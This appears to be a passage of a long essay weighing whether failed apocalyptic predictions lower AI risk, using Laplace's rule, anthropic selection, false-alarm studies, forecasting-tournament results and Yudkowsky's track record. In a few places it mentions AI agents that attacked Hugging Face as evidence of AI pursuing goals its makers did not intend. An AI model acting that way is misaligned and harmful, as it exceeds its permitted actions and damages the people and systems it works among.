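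In more than three billion years, evolution has not produced an organism that eats everything. This is some evidence against gray goo, especially if the machines would have to work much as cells do, but it is weaker evidence for machines made of materials that no organism uses. The missed dates add little reassurance, because they reflect how hard an assembler is to build rather than how dangerous it would be.

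Humans have also survived many natural epidemics. But natural selection favours diseases that spread, not diseases that kill everyone, and a researcher could aim for a mix of contagiousness and lethality that selection would rarely produce. In 2011 two laboratories showed that they could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Past survival of natural disease therefore gives only limited reassurance about engineered disease. The record of accidents is hard to assess when a government can withhold the evidence. If China had released its laboratory records and early samples in 2020, Rees and Pinker might have settled their bet on the facts.

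Mirror bacteria have never been found in nature, so there is no natural record from which to judge their danger. Every known organism descends from ancestors whose molecules had the same handedness, and evolution cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Scientists can study parts of the danger separately, such as how immune cells respond to nonliving mirror-image molecules. A complete test would require making the organism, which is why scientists with the most relevant expertise have proposed that no one make it.

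## What past failures show about the next prediction

Baldwin, Ehrlich and others predicted doom and were wrong, and many people conclude that those who fear AI are wrong too. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026), a short column, puts the point in its popular form: dire predictions have accompanied "every so-called dangerous advance". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many people have predicted a technological apocalypse.
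2. All of them were wrong.
3. So the present prediction is probably wrong too.

The first premise is true, but the second is too broad. Morgenthau and Wells gave no date, Rees's even odds run until 2100, and Szilard never said that anybody would build a cobalt bomb. The remaining predictions, such as Baldwin's, Ehrlich's and McPherson's, were confident and had deadlines, and all of them failed.

The conclusion that doom is unlikely is weaker than it sounds, because many people who fear AI already accept it. Hubinger's estimate of a more than ten percent chance, for example, is compatible with it. To refute him, a sceptic has to show that the chance is far below ten percent, which is much harder.

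### Why false predictions might keep coming

In his April 2026 Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor gives a better reason for distrust because he tries to explain the errors. He thinks "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

He describes a cycle that begins when intellectuals notice something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. This takes looser arguments, though the careful writers say which steps they trust least. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats, and much of the public comes to believe that the end is near. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest and another story takes its place, usually because they are tired of waiting and not because anyone has refuted the argument.

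Landau-Taylor argues that the crucial mistake is to infer "soon" from "possible", and that elaborate calculations can hide this mistake. He cites Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 forecast of advanced AI. She said it assumed a "relatively unrealistic" path of development because that path was simpler to analyse.

If Landau-Taylor is right about the demand, a prediction's popularity is almost no evidence for it. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization, and people would certainly raise the alarm if it were going to. If they also raised the alarm about 5 percent of the technologies that would not destroy civilization, hearing it should increase the estimate to about 17 percent. If they raised it about 90 percent of those technologies, the estimate should increase only to 1.1 percent. Landau-Taylor is in effect arguing that the second case is closer to the truth.

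The evidence for a steady demand for apocalyptic predictions is mixed. Fears do seem to replace one another. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, observes that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet, although the planet is still warming. But she was writing in the month of the Hugging Face attack, and people may have been reacting to news of it.

Landau-Taylor's own history also counts against the idea that demand for apocalyptic predictions is constant. He finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would end with it, but the public hardly noticed. The popular fear began only after 1918, when millions of people had just seen what industrial weapons could do, so it seems to have been at least partly a response to evidence.

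Other stories, including gray goo, engineered pandemics and accelerator disasters, never frightened the public much. Landau-Taylor thinks this is because they fit poorly with the idea of a civilization destroyed by its own hubris, and because the best activists chose other causes. This may be true, but gray goo is a very clear example of hubris. If the theory can explain gray goo's failure as easily as it could have explained its success, it is hard to test.

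Many older predictions leapt from "possible" to "soon." The AI forecasts of late 2026 do this less, because the forecasters have measurements, though disputed, of how fast AI is improving. But the forecasts still leap from very capable AI to catastrophe. Landau-Taylor, who wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and insist on a full argument for every step, rather than dismiss AI because earlier predictions failed.

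### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander has answered a much cruder version of the argument, in which some people suggest that AI will be fine because rulers once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that people have also feared things that did turn out badly, and have failed to worry about things that later killed many people, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. Anyone who wants to use past false alarms to judge new fears has to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has done that.

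He admits that his own side argues in a similar way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That is one case of an expert wrongly calling something impossible, and it is no better evidence about AI than the coffee example.

Alexander also points out that it matters how someone found an example. A person who goes looking for a scare that came to nothing will certainly find one, so the discovery is worth almost nothing. An unbiased survey of scares would be worth more. (Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and he notes that people did organize revolutions in them.)

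Alexander's reply refutes the coffee argument but only weakens Landau-Taylor's, which is closer to a survey. None of the predictions in the class Landau-Taylor surveys came true. Tobacco and lead killed millions of people, but those who warned about them were not predicting the end of civilization. Part of Alexander's objection still holds, because Landau-Taylor's survey is also biased. It concentrates on the most popular stories, which may be less reliable than warnings that only specialists heard.

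### What ten failures prove

Suppose people have made ten independent predictions of doom and all ten failed. How much that proves depends on how likely the forecasters said doom was:

| Probability of doom each time | Chance that all ten predictions fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion |

Ten failed predictions in a row are strong evidence against a forecaster who gave each one a 90 percent chance, but much weaker evidence against one who gave each a 10 percent chance. Ten straight failures would happen about 35 percent of the time if the chance was 10 percent each time, and about 99 percent of the time if it was 0.1 percent, or almost no risk. The ten failures therefore favour "almost no risk" over "10 percent each time" by only about 2.8 to 1.

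Someone who began by trusting those two views equally would have put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. After the ten failures, they should lower that to about 2.7 percent for an eleventh case. It would take 45 independent failures to favour the view with the lower estimate by 100 to 1.

There have been far more than 45 predictions, but few of them were independent. Lethal fallout, nuclear winter and Morgenthau's third world war all required a major nuclear war, so the absence of that war explains why none of the three happened. Landau-Taylor's main stories before AI are war with ever more powerful weapons, nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. If those count as six independent failures, which is generous, the ratio is about 1.9 to 1.

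The inductive argument is therefore strongest against highly confident predictions. If the next forecaster puts the chance of doom at 90 percent with no better evidence than the last few had, readers can reasonably give that number little weight. Yudkowsky and Soares are about that confident, but only about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI by current methods. Nobody has done so, so their prediction is still untested.

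### Eighty-one safe years

Another approach sets aside the predictions and counts the years without a catastrophe. Laplace, who wrote about the accumulating risk from comets, also proposed a rule for such cases, called the rule of succession. If something has not happened in *n* years, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) of happening in the next year. Toby Ord presented the rule at a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a simple way to make a first estimate of how likely an unprecedented event is.

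The rule starts from the assumption that every yearly hazard rate from zero to 100 percent is equally likely. Each safe year then makes the high rates less believable. After *n* safe years, the chance of getting through the next *m* years is:

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Humanity has had 81 safe years since the first atomic bombs in 1945. The chance of 25 more is therefore 82 ÷ 107, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance of catastrophe by the end of 2051.

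That result is startling for a record without a single catastrophe, and the method has a poor reputation. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of the idea, reports that the logician John Venn, the economist John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed it. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the rule follows from knowing almost nothing about the rate, but gives no reason to think that anyone knows so little. Here it assumes that an observer in 1945 should have seen an even chance that the hazard rate was above 50 percent a year.

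Here is what happens to the 25-year risk if somebody starts from other assumptions and learns from the same 81 years:

| Starting assumption about the yearly hazard rate | 25-year risk before the record | 25-year risk after 81 safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% is equally likely (Laplace) | 96% | 23% |
| Rates close to 0 or 100% are more likely than those between (Jeffreys) | 89% | 13% |
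| Anything from 0 to 1% is equally likely | 12% | 10% |
| A 50% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise as Laplace assumed | 48% | 0.3% |

The second row uses an alternative by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, also meant to represent ignorance. The third describes someone who was sure from the start that the rate was at most one percent a year. That person learns very little from eight safe decades, because they were likely to be safe anyway.

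Laplace's rule oddly gives no weight to the possibility that the catastrophe can never happen. The last row corrects this by allowing for zero risk, which quickly becomes the most probable explanation as safe years accumulate. But the correction makes zero risk look too likely, because the only alternative includes many absurdly high rates that the record was bound to refute.

The starting date matters just as much. The 25-year risk is 9 percent if the count starts with the beginnings of industry around 1770, 0.01 percent if it starts with the origin of the human species about 200,000 years ago, and 83 percent if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Each date is a natural choice for somebody, and the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

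Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, address the smaller problem that the rule's answer also depends on whether one counts in days, years or decades. Their version divides the length of the future period by the combined length of past and future. Counting from 1945, the result for the next 25 years is 25 ÷ 106, or 24 percent, though someone still has to choose 1945 as the starting year.

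As with the absence of nuclear war, the 81 safe years can rule out a high constant risk, such as 10 percent a year, but they cannot show whether the risk over the next 25 years is 10 percent or about 0.3 percent.

### Choosing the comparison

The arithmetic above takes for granted that the past cases resemble the new one. Four reference classes come up most often in arguments about AI:

| Reference class | What happened | Main weakness of the comparison |
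|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end of the world | All failed | Most had no physical mechanism |
| Powerful new technologies | None ended civilization | Earlier machines did not make plans |
| Extinctions of species | A typical mammal species lasts about a million years | The causes were mostly natural |
| Encounters with a stronger rival | The weaker side often lost its land, its freedom or its existence | People build and train this rival |

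In a discussion under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the EA Forum, the political scientist Ryan Briggs defends the comparison with prophecy. He calls fear of AI a close match for messianic prophecy in "modern secular clothing" and finds the resemblance too exceptional to ignore. But Jason Wagner, another reader he quotes, suggests that the danger might be real and so strange that people fall back on the stories they know. A religious-sounding account of a hazard is a reason to check the evidence for it, but has little bearing on whether the hazard exists.

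Of the reference classes with a physical connection to AI, new technologies give the most comforting estimate. If we count a hundred major inventions, none of which ended civilization, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a one percent chance of doing so. The count is arbitrary, and Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, would say that a hundred safe draws prove little about the remaining balls. Still, the class includes many inventions that alarmed people at the time, such as electricity and railways.

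The record of species is more useful for showing how small the natural risks are. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that if the natural extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years. Natural extinction within the next few decades is therefore extremely unlikely, but the calculation deliberately excludes risks that people create.

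The last class is the most frightening. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. In New Zealand, Polynesian settlers hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction in less than two centuries. Landau-Taylor thinks the idea that nonhuman minds would compete with humanity is obvious, and says it has inspired stories of robot uprisings since *R.U.R.* But people choose the Neanderthals and the moa as examples because they ended badly. Dogs and wheat have benefited greatly from living alongside a stronger species, and rats have survived alongside it without deliberate help.

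AI belongs in the last class, rather than with new technologies, if it will act as a rival with goals of its own. Whether it will is the original disagreement, so neither side can settle it by choosing a reference class. Someone who thinks AI will remain a tool will group it with technologies, and someone who accepts the second and third premises of the argument about AI escaping control will group it with rivals.

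A forecaster who is unsure whether to compare AI to earlier new technologies or to stronger rivals can use both comparisons. Suppose she gives the first a weight of 90 percent and the second 10 percent, and that the first implies a one percent chance of disaster and the second a 30 percent chance. Her overall estimate is 3.9 percent, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the comparison she thinks is probably wrong. Finding out how AI systems behave would improve her estimate more than collecting more failed predictions.

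### Evidence that only survivors can see

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the evidence. *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this effect to reply to the inductive argument, saying that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job", since people can only ever catch them being wrong.

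The post relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which deals mainly with natural dangers such as asteroids and enormous volcanic eruptions. A thousand imaginary planets can illustrate its simplest model. Each has a 50 percent chance of a huge eruption, which intelligent life has only a 10 percent chance of surviving. On average, 500 planets escape an eruption, and 50 of the other 500 still have survivors. That makes 550 planets with somebody to study the past, and only 50 of them, about 9 percent, have an eruption to find.

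The true chance of an eruption was 50 percent, 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' records. The gap widens as the eruptions get deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates from the historical record for an event that would certainly kill everyone.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He argues that it leaves out the most important piece of evidence, which is that we survived.

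Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets and 1,000 safe ones. In each period, a dangerous planet has a 50 percent chance of an eruption and a safe one has a 1 percent chance, and any eruption kills everyone on the planet. After one period, people remain on 500 dangerous planets and 990 safe ones, so about two in three survivors live on a safe planet. After ten periods, people remain on about one dangerous planet and 904 safe ones. The survivors then have excellent reason to think their planet is safe, even though none of them could have lived through an eruption there.

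When eruptions are only sometimes fatal, survivors have probably had fewer of them than expected from their planet's true rate, which is a reason to raise the estimate of that rate. But their survival also suggests that the true rate is low, which is a reason to lower the estimate. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, so with a long enough record the observed frequency is the right estimate.

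Thomas supports this with a story about two people who study the record of the Earth's eruptions, Jill from the safety of Mars and Jack on Earth. Only Jill could have found a dead planet, but they both know the same facts about the Earth's history, so Thomas sees no reason why they should disagree about the risk. The only thing Jack knows that Jill does not is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to the risk of an eruption.

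A more familiar comparison seems to support the other side. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch no small fish and learn nothing about how many there are. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Humanity's long survival is similar evidence that the planet is not dangerous, because we would have been unlikely to last this long on a dangerous one.

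Thomas expects other philosophers to dispute one of his assumptions, about how people should treat the fact that they exist. Someone who takes their own existence for granted before weighing any evidence learns nothing from having survived. But it would be strange if Jack had to ignore evidence that Jill can use, and Thomas seems to have the stronger argument.

Even if he were wrong, the selection effect would account for very few of the failed predictions, because it applies only to predictions that everyone would die. If bombers had wiped out European civilization, people on other continents would have noticed, and Ehrlich's famines would have left billions of witnesses.

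Survivors can also learn from smaller disasters. If wars and engineered diseases often came close to killing everyone, we would expect them to kill a tenth of humanity more often still. The Second World War killed about 3 percent, and no war or accident since has killed one percent. This is some evidence against a high risk of extinction from the kinds of disaster that range from small to large. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI system, which might do little visible harm until it was able to win.

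Past survival provides little evidence about a danger that has only just appeared. Humanity's first 199,900 years provide no evidence about how governments handle nuclear weapons, and the 81 years since 1945 provide none about AI systems that could defeat every human institution, because nobody has built such a system.

### Warnings that proved right

Alexander's point about neglected dangers deserves a closer look, because the record of ignored warnings is long. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, collects dozens of cases. These are four of the best-known hazards:

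| Hazard | Early warning | Decisive response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | British factory inspectors described the harm to workers in 1898 | Britain banned the last main type in 1999 | 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | Doctors objected at a US government conference in 1925 | Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021 | 96 years |
| Tobacco | British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 | A global treaty on tobacco control took effect in 2005 | 55 years |
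| Damage to the ozone layer | Two chemists predicted it in 1974 | Governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible in 1987 | 13 years |

Tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year. The European Environment Agency concludes that late action on known hazards has killed millions of people and damaged nature and the economy.

Asbestos, lead and tobacco had already made people ill when the warnings began, so researchers could count the victims and doubters could ask to see the figures. Researchers have no such figures for a technological apocalypse, because one has never happened.

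The ozone layer is a better parallel. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from laboratory chemistry that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any loss, and manufacturers dismissed the idea as speculation. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a far greater loss than the models had predicted. A NASA team later simulated a world without the 1987 treaty limiting these gases and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been destroyed by 2065.

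A theoretical warning about a new global danger can be right, and can even understate the danger. But Molina and Rowland described a chain of chemical reactions that other scientists could test one by one in the laboratory. Some steps in the argument about AI can also be tested, such as whether good behaviour carries over from training, but nobody knows how to test others safely.

### How common are false alarms?

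Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count the precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary. The editors of the agency's first volume had asked industry representatives for examples and received none they considered suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 hazards that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation.

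The researchers counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies or, if there were none, national agencies and scientific journals.

| Verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
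| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Critics have called several serious hazards false alarms, including asbestos in schools and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. This is a reason to be wary of any list of scares that came to nothing.

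The swine flu case shows how reasonable people can raise a false alarm. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years, which also fitted the timing. President Gerald Ford, who said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution", decided to vaccinate the whole country.

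Officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. There had been no epidemic, and some of those vaccinated had developed a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease, including six deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

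Hansen and Tickner count four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. Their count cannot support that conclusion or show how often warnings turn out to be false, because they began with a list of disputed cases rather than a sample of all warnings. They also admit that sorting the cases took judgement.

The two tests keep the number of false alarms low as well. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that opposes much environmental regulation, complains in an article for Cambridge Network that a scare cannot count as a false alarm unless a government acted on it. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, for example, was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies had found no link, and it did harm because many parents refused to vaccinate their children. But it was classed as an "unregulated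 alarm" because no government restricted the vaccine.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more technical criticism of an earlier version of the study. He found that it classed highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious safety assumptions as true values. The final list gives some support to this criticism, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

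If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms, at most 28 real risks, and 32 undecided cases. At least one of the eleven was real, because the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women. Whatever the exact numbers, experts who warn of a new hazard have been right often enough that earlier failures alone are not a good reason to dismiss a warning. But none of the 88 cases was a prediction that civilization would end, so the study provides little evidence about how often such predictions are right.

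Ignoring a real warning can also do more harm than acting on a false alarm. If a precaution always works and costs one percent of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above one percent, even if 98 out of 100 such alarms are false. People buy fire insurance for their houses even though the premiums are usually higher than their expected loss.

A precaution that does great harm itself, as India's sterilization campaign did, needs a much higher probability of disaster to justify it. The long record of confident but mistaken predictions should count for more in such cases. For example, the constant surveillance that Bostrom considers would require far stronger evidence than a rule that AI companies must monitor their own agents.

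## Whether a forecaster's record shows whom to believe

Ehrlich's mistakes are weak evidence about how well Christiano predicts. A reader who cannot settle the argument about AI might learn more from how well the people now making it have predicted other things. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, set out to test this with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

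### The tournament

The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. From June to October they worked through 59 questions, some with several parts. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, they first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went. They typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

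The tournament's organizers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), they instead paid for arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to disaster, and accurate guesses about how other people would answer.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median estimates for 2100:

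| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate was about eight times the other group's, and least about nuclear war. Hardly anyone changed their mind during the four months of argument.

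Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, knowing that nobody could soon check a forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. That is weak evidence against their judgement, though knowing what other people think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

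Some participants had simpler explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion was spread over too many questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament, and many superforecasters assumed that recent progress in AI was hype. Others blamed the format, in which they typed comments to near-strangers and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply.

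The experts were also an unusual sample of specialists. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out. In a separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety arguments were also the least worried. Learning the arguments might make them worry more, or people who find the arguments unconvincing may stop reading about them.

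The exact percentages may also be unreliable. When the institute asked members of the public for odds such as "one in a million" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody measured it.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

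| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, and the superforecasters more so. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they may provide little more evidence than one result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

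The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the real one. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

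Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

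### Why accuracy did not separate the two sides

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-term questions with their long-run estimates of risk and found correlations close to zero, so those who expected catastrophe were about as accurate as those who did not. This is evidence against dismissing the worriers as poor forecasters, and against the idea that sceptics would come to share their worry if they were better at forecasting.

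It does not follow that 0.38 percent and 3 percent are equally good estimates, or that skill is useless for long-range questions. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and a noisy measure hides real correlations. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk were 0.3, but luck caused 84 percent of the variation in people's scores. The institute would then expect to observe:

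0.3 × √0.16 = 0.12

Among 169 people, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the researchers could easily miss the real effect.

A more basic problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed surprisingly little on 45 shorter-run questions. If two people make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

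Being wrong about the speed of AI also explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the organizers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38 to 1 percent, still a third of the experts' original figure. A superforecaster could therefore admit being wrong about every benchmark and still think extinction very unlikely.

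The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The result will be a better test of their views on AI, but it still won't test their views on whether AI would kill anyone.

### What forecasters have done since

In 2025 the institute began to survey a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, roughly every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The typical expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The figure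 for 2027 was 10 percent, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), and the superforecasters largely agreed.

AI solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that leading forecasters, both human and AI, had that summer given only a 5 percent chance of this happening in 2026. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields keep underestimating how fast it will progress.

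The superforecasters have changed their minds more than the experts have. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

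Even so, both groups may have been too cautious again. Their median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, a new Anthropic model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

Although these forecasters expected AI sooner, about 70 percent of the superforecasters and 58 percent of the experts thought its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

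### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has predicted doom for longer than almost anyone else in the debate, and in 2022 he began to write as if it were nearly certain. That June, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of any other thoughtful person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, also takes the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent.

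His main evidence is three predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought people would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. He wanted people to build a superhuman AI first because he saw no other way to survive. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build one, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and the institute he had co-founded began to design a new programming language for the purpose. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived.

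In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers with "a brain in a box in a basement". After some deep insights, they would write a program that improved its own code and soon overtook the world, without much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. The leading AI companies have since used enormous amounts of computing power and data, so Hanson was closer on that point. But he also praised a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

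Yudkowsky's defenders usually say that he was very young. He was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay, and he has since disavowed all his work from before 2003. Garfinkel replies that 20 is not that young, and that the old belief closely resembles the current one, since both express extreme confidence that a new technology will soon bring doom. As Garfinkel remembers it, the disavowal explains why Yudkowsky was slow to see the danger of misaligned AI but does not address his overconfidence. Neither defence applies to the 2008 debate, when Yudkowsky was in his late twenties.

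Garfinkel admits that he picked examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, and that a full survey would be more favorable. He thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes, but it means that the essay cannot show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Some of Yudkowsky's other forecasts have held up well. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8 percent, and the tournament's superforecasters later gave 2.3 percent. Yudkowsky also argued, long before anyone could test it, that a capable AI would not automatically want what its makers wanted, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for that.

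In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that people with spotless records have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. For example, if Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of a claim, a reader who halves his confidence would still give it a 45 percent chance of being true.

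Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker does not make someone's probabilities reliable. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, pointed out that the probabilities matter for practical decisions. Work on preventing extinction from disease would make a difference only if AI did not kill everyone. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone should therefore value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth, while someone who puts the chance at 50 percent should only halve its value.

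Garfinkel and Ngo can both be right, because they are discussing different uses of a record. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his near-certainty. Some of his failed predictions also matter less than others to what he and Soares argue now. Their book starts from how large companies train huge models, and doesn't depend on a basement team or on nanotechnology by 2010. A critic might find it suspicious that Yudkowsky kept his conclusion when the scenario behind it didn't hold up. That can happen because a danger has several possible causes, but also because someone settled on the conclusion before finding arguments for it.

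### The sceptics' record

People who doubted that AI would soon manage some task have made equally bad predictions:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1997: the astrophysicist Piet Hut says a computer may need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go | A program beat one of the best players 19 years later |
| January 2023: Bryan Caplan bets that AI will not get mostly A grades on his economics exams by 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one in March 2023 |
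| December 2024: the median of over 1,000 AI researchers is about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics | AI solved one in 2026 |
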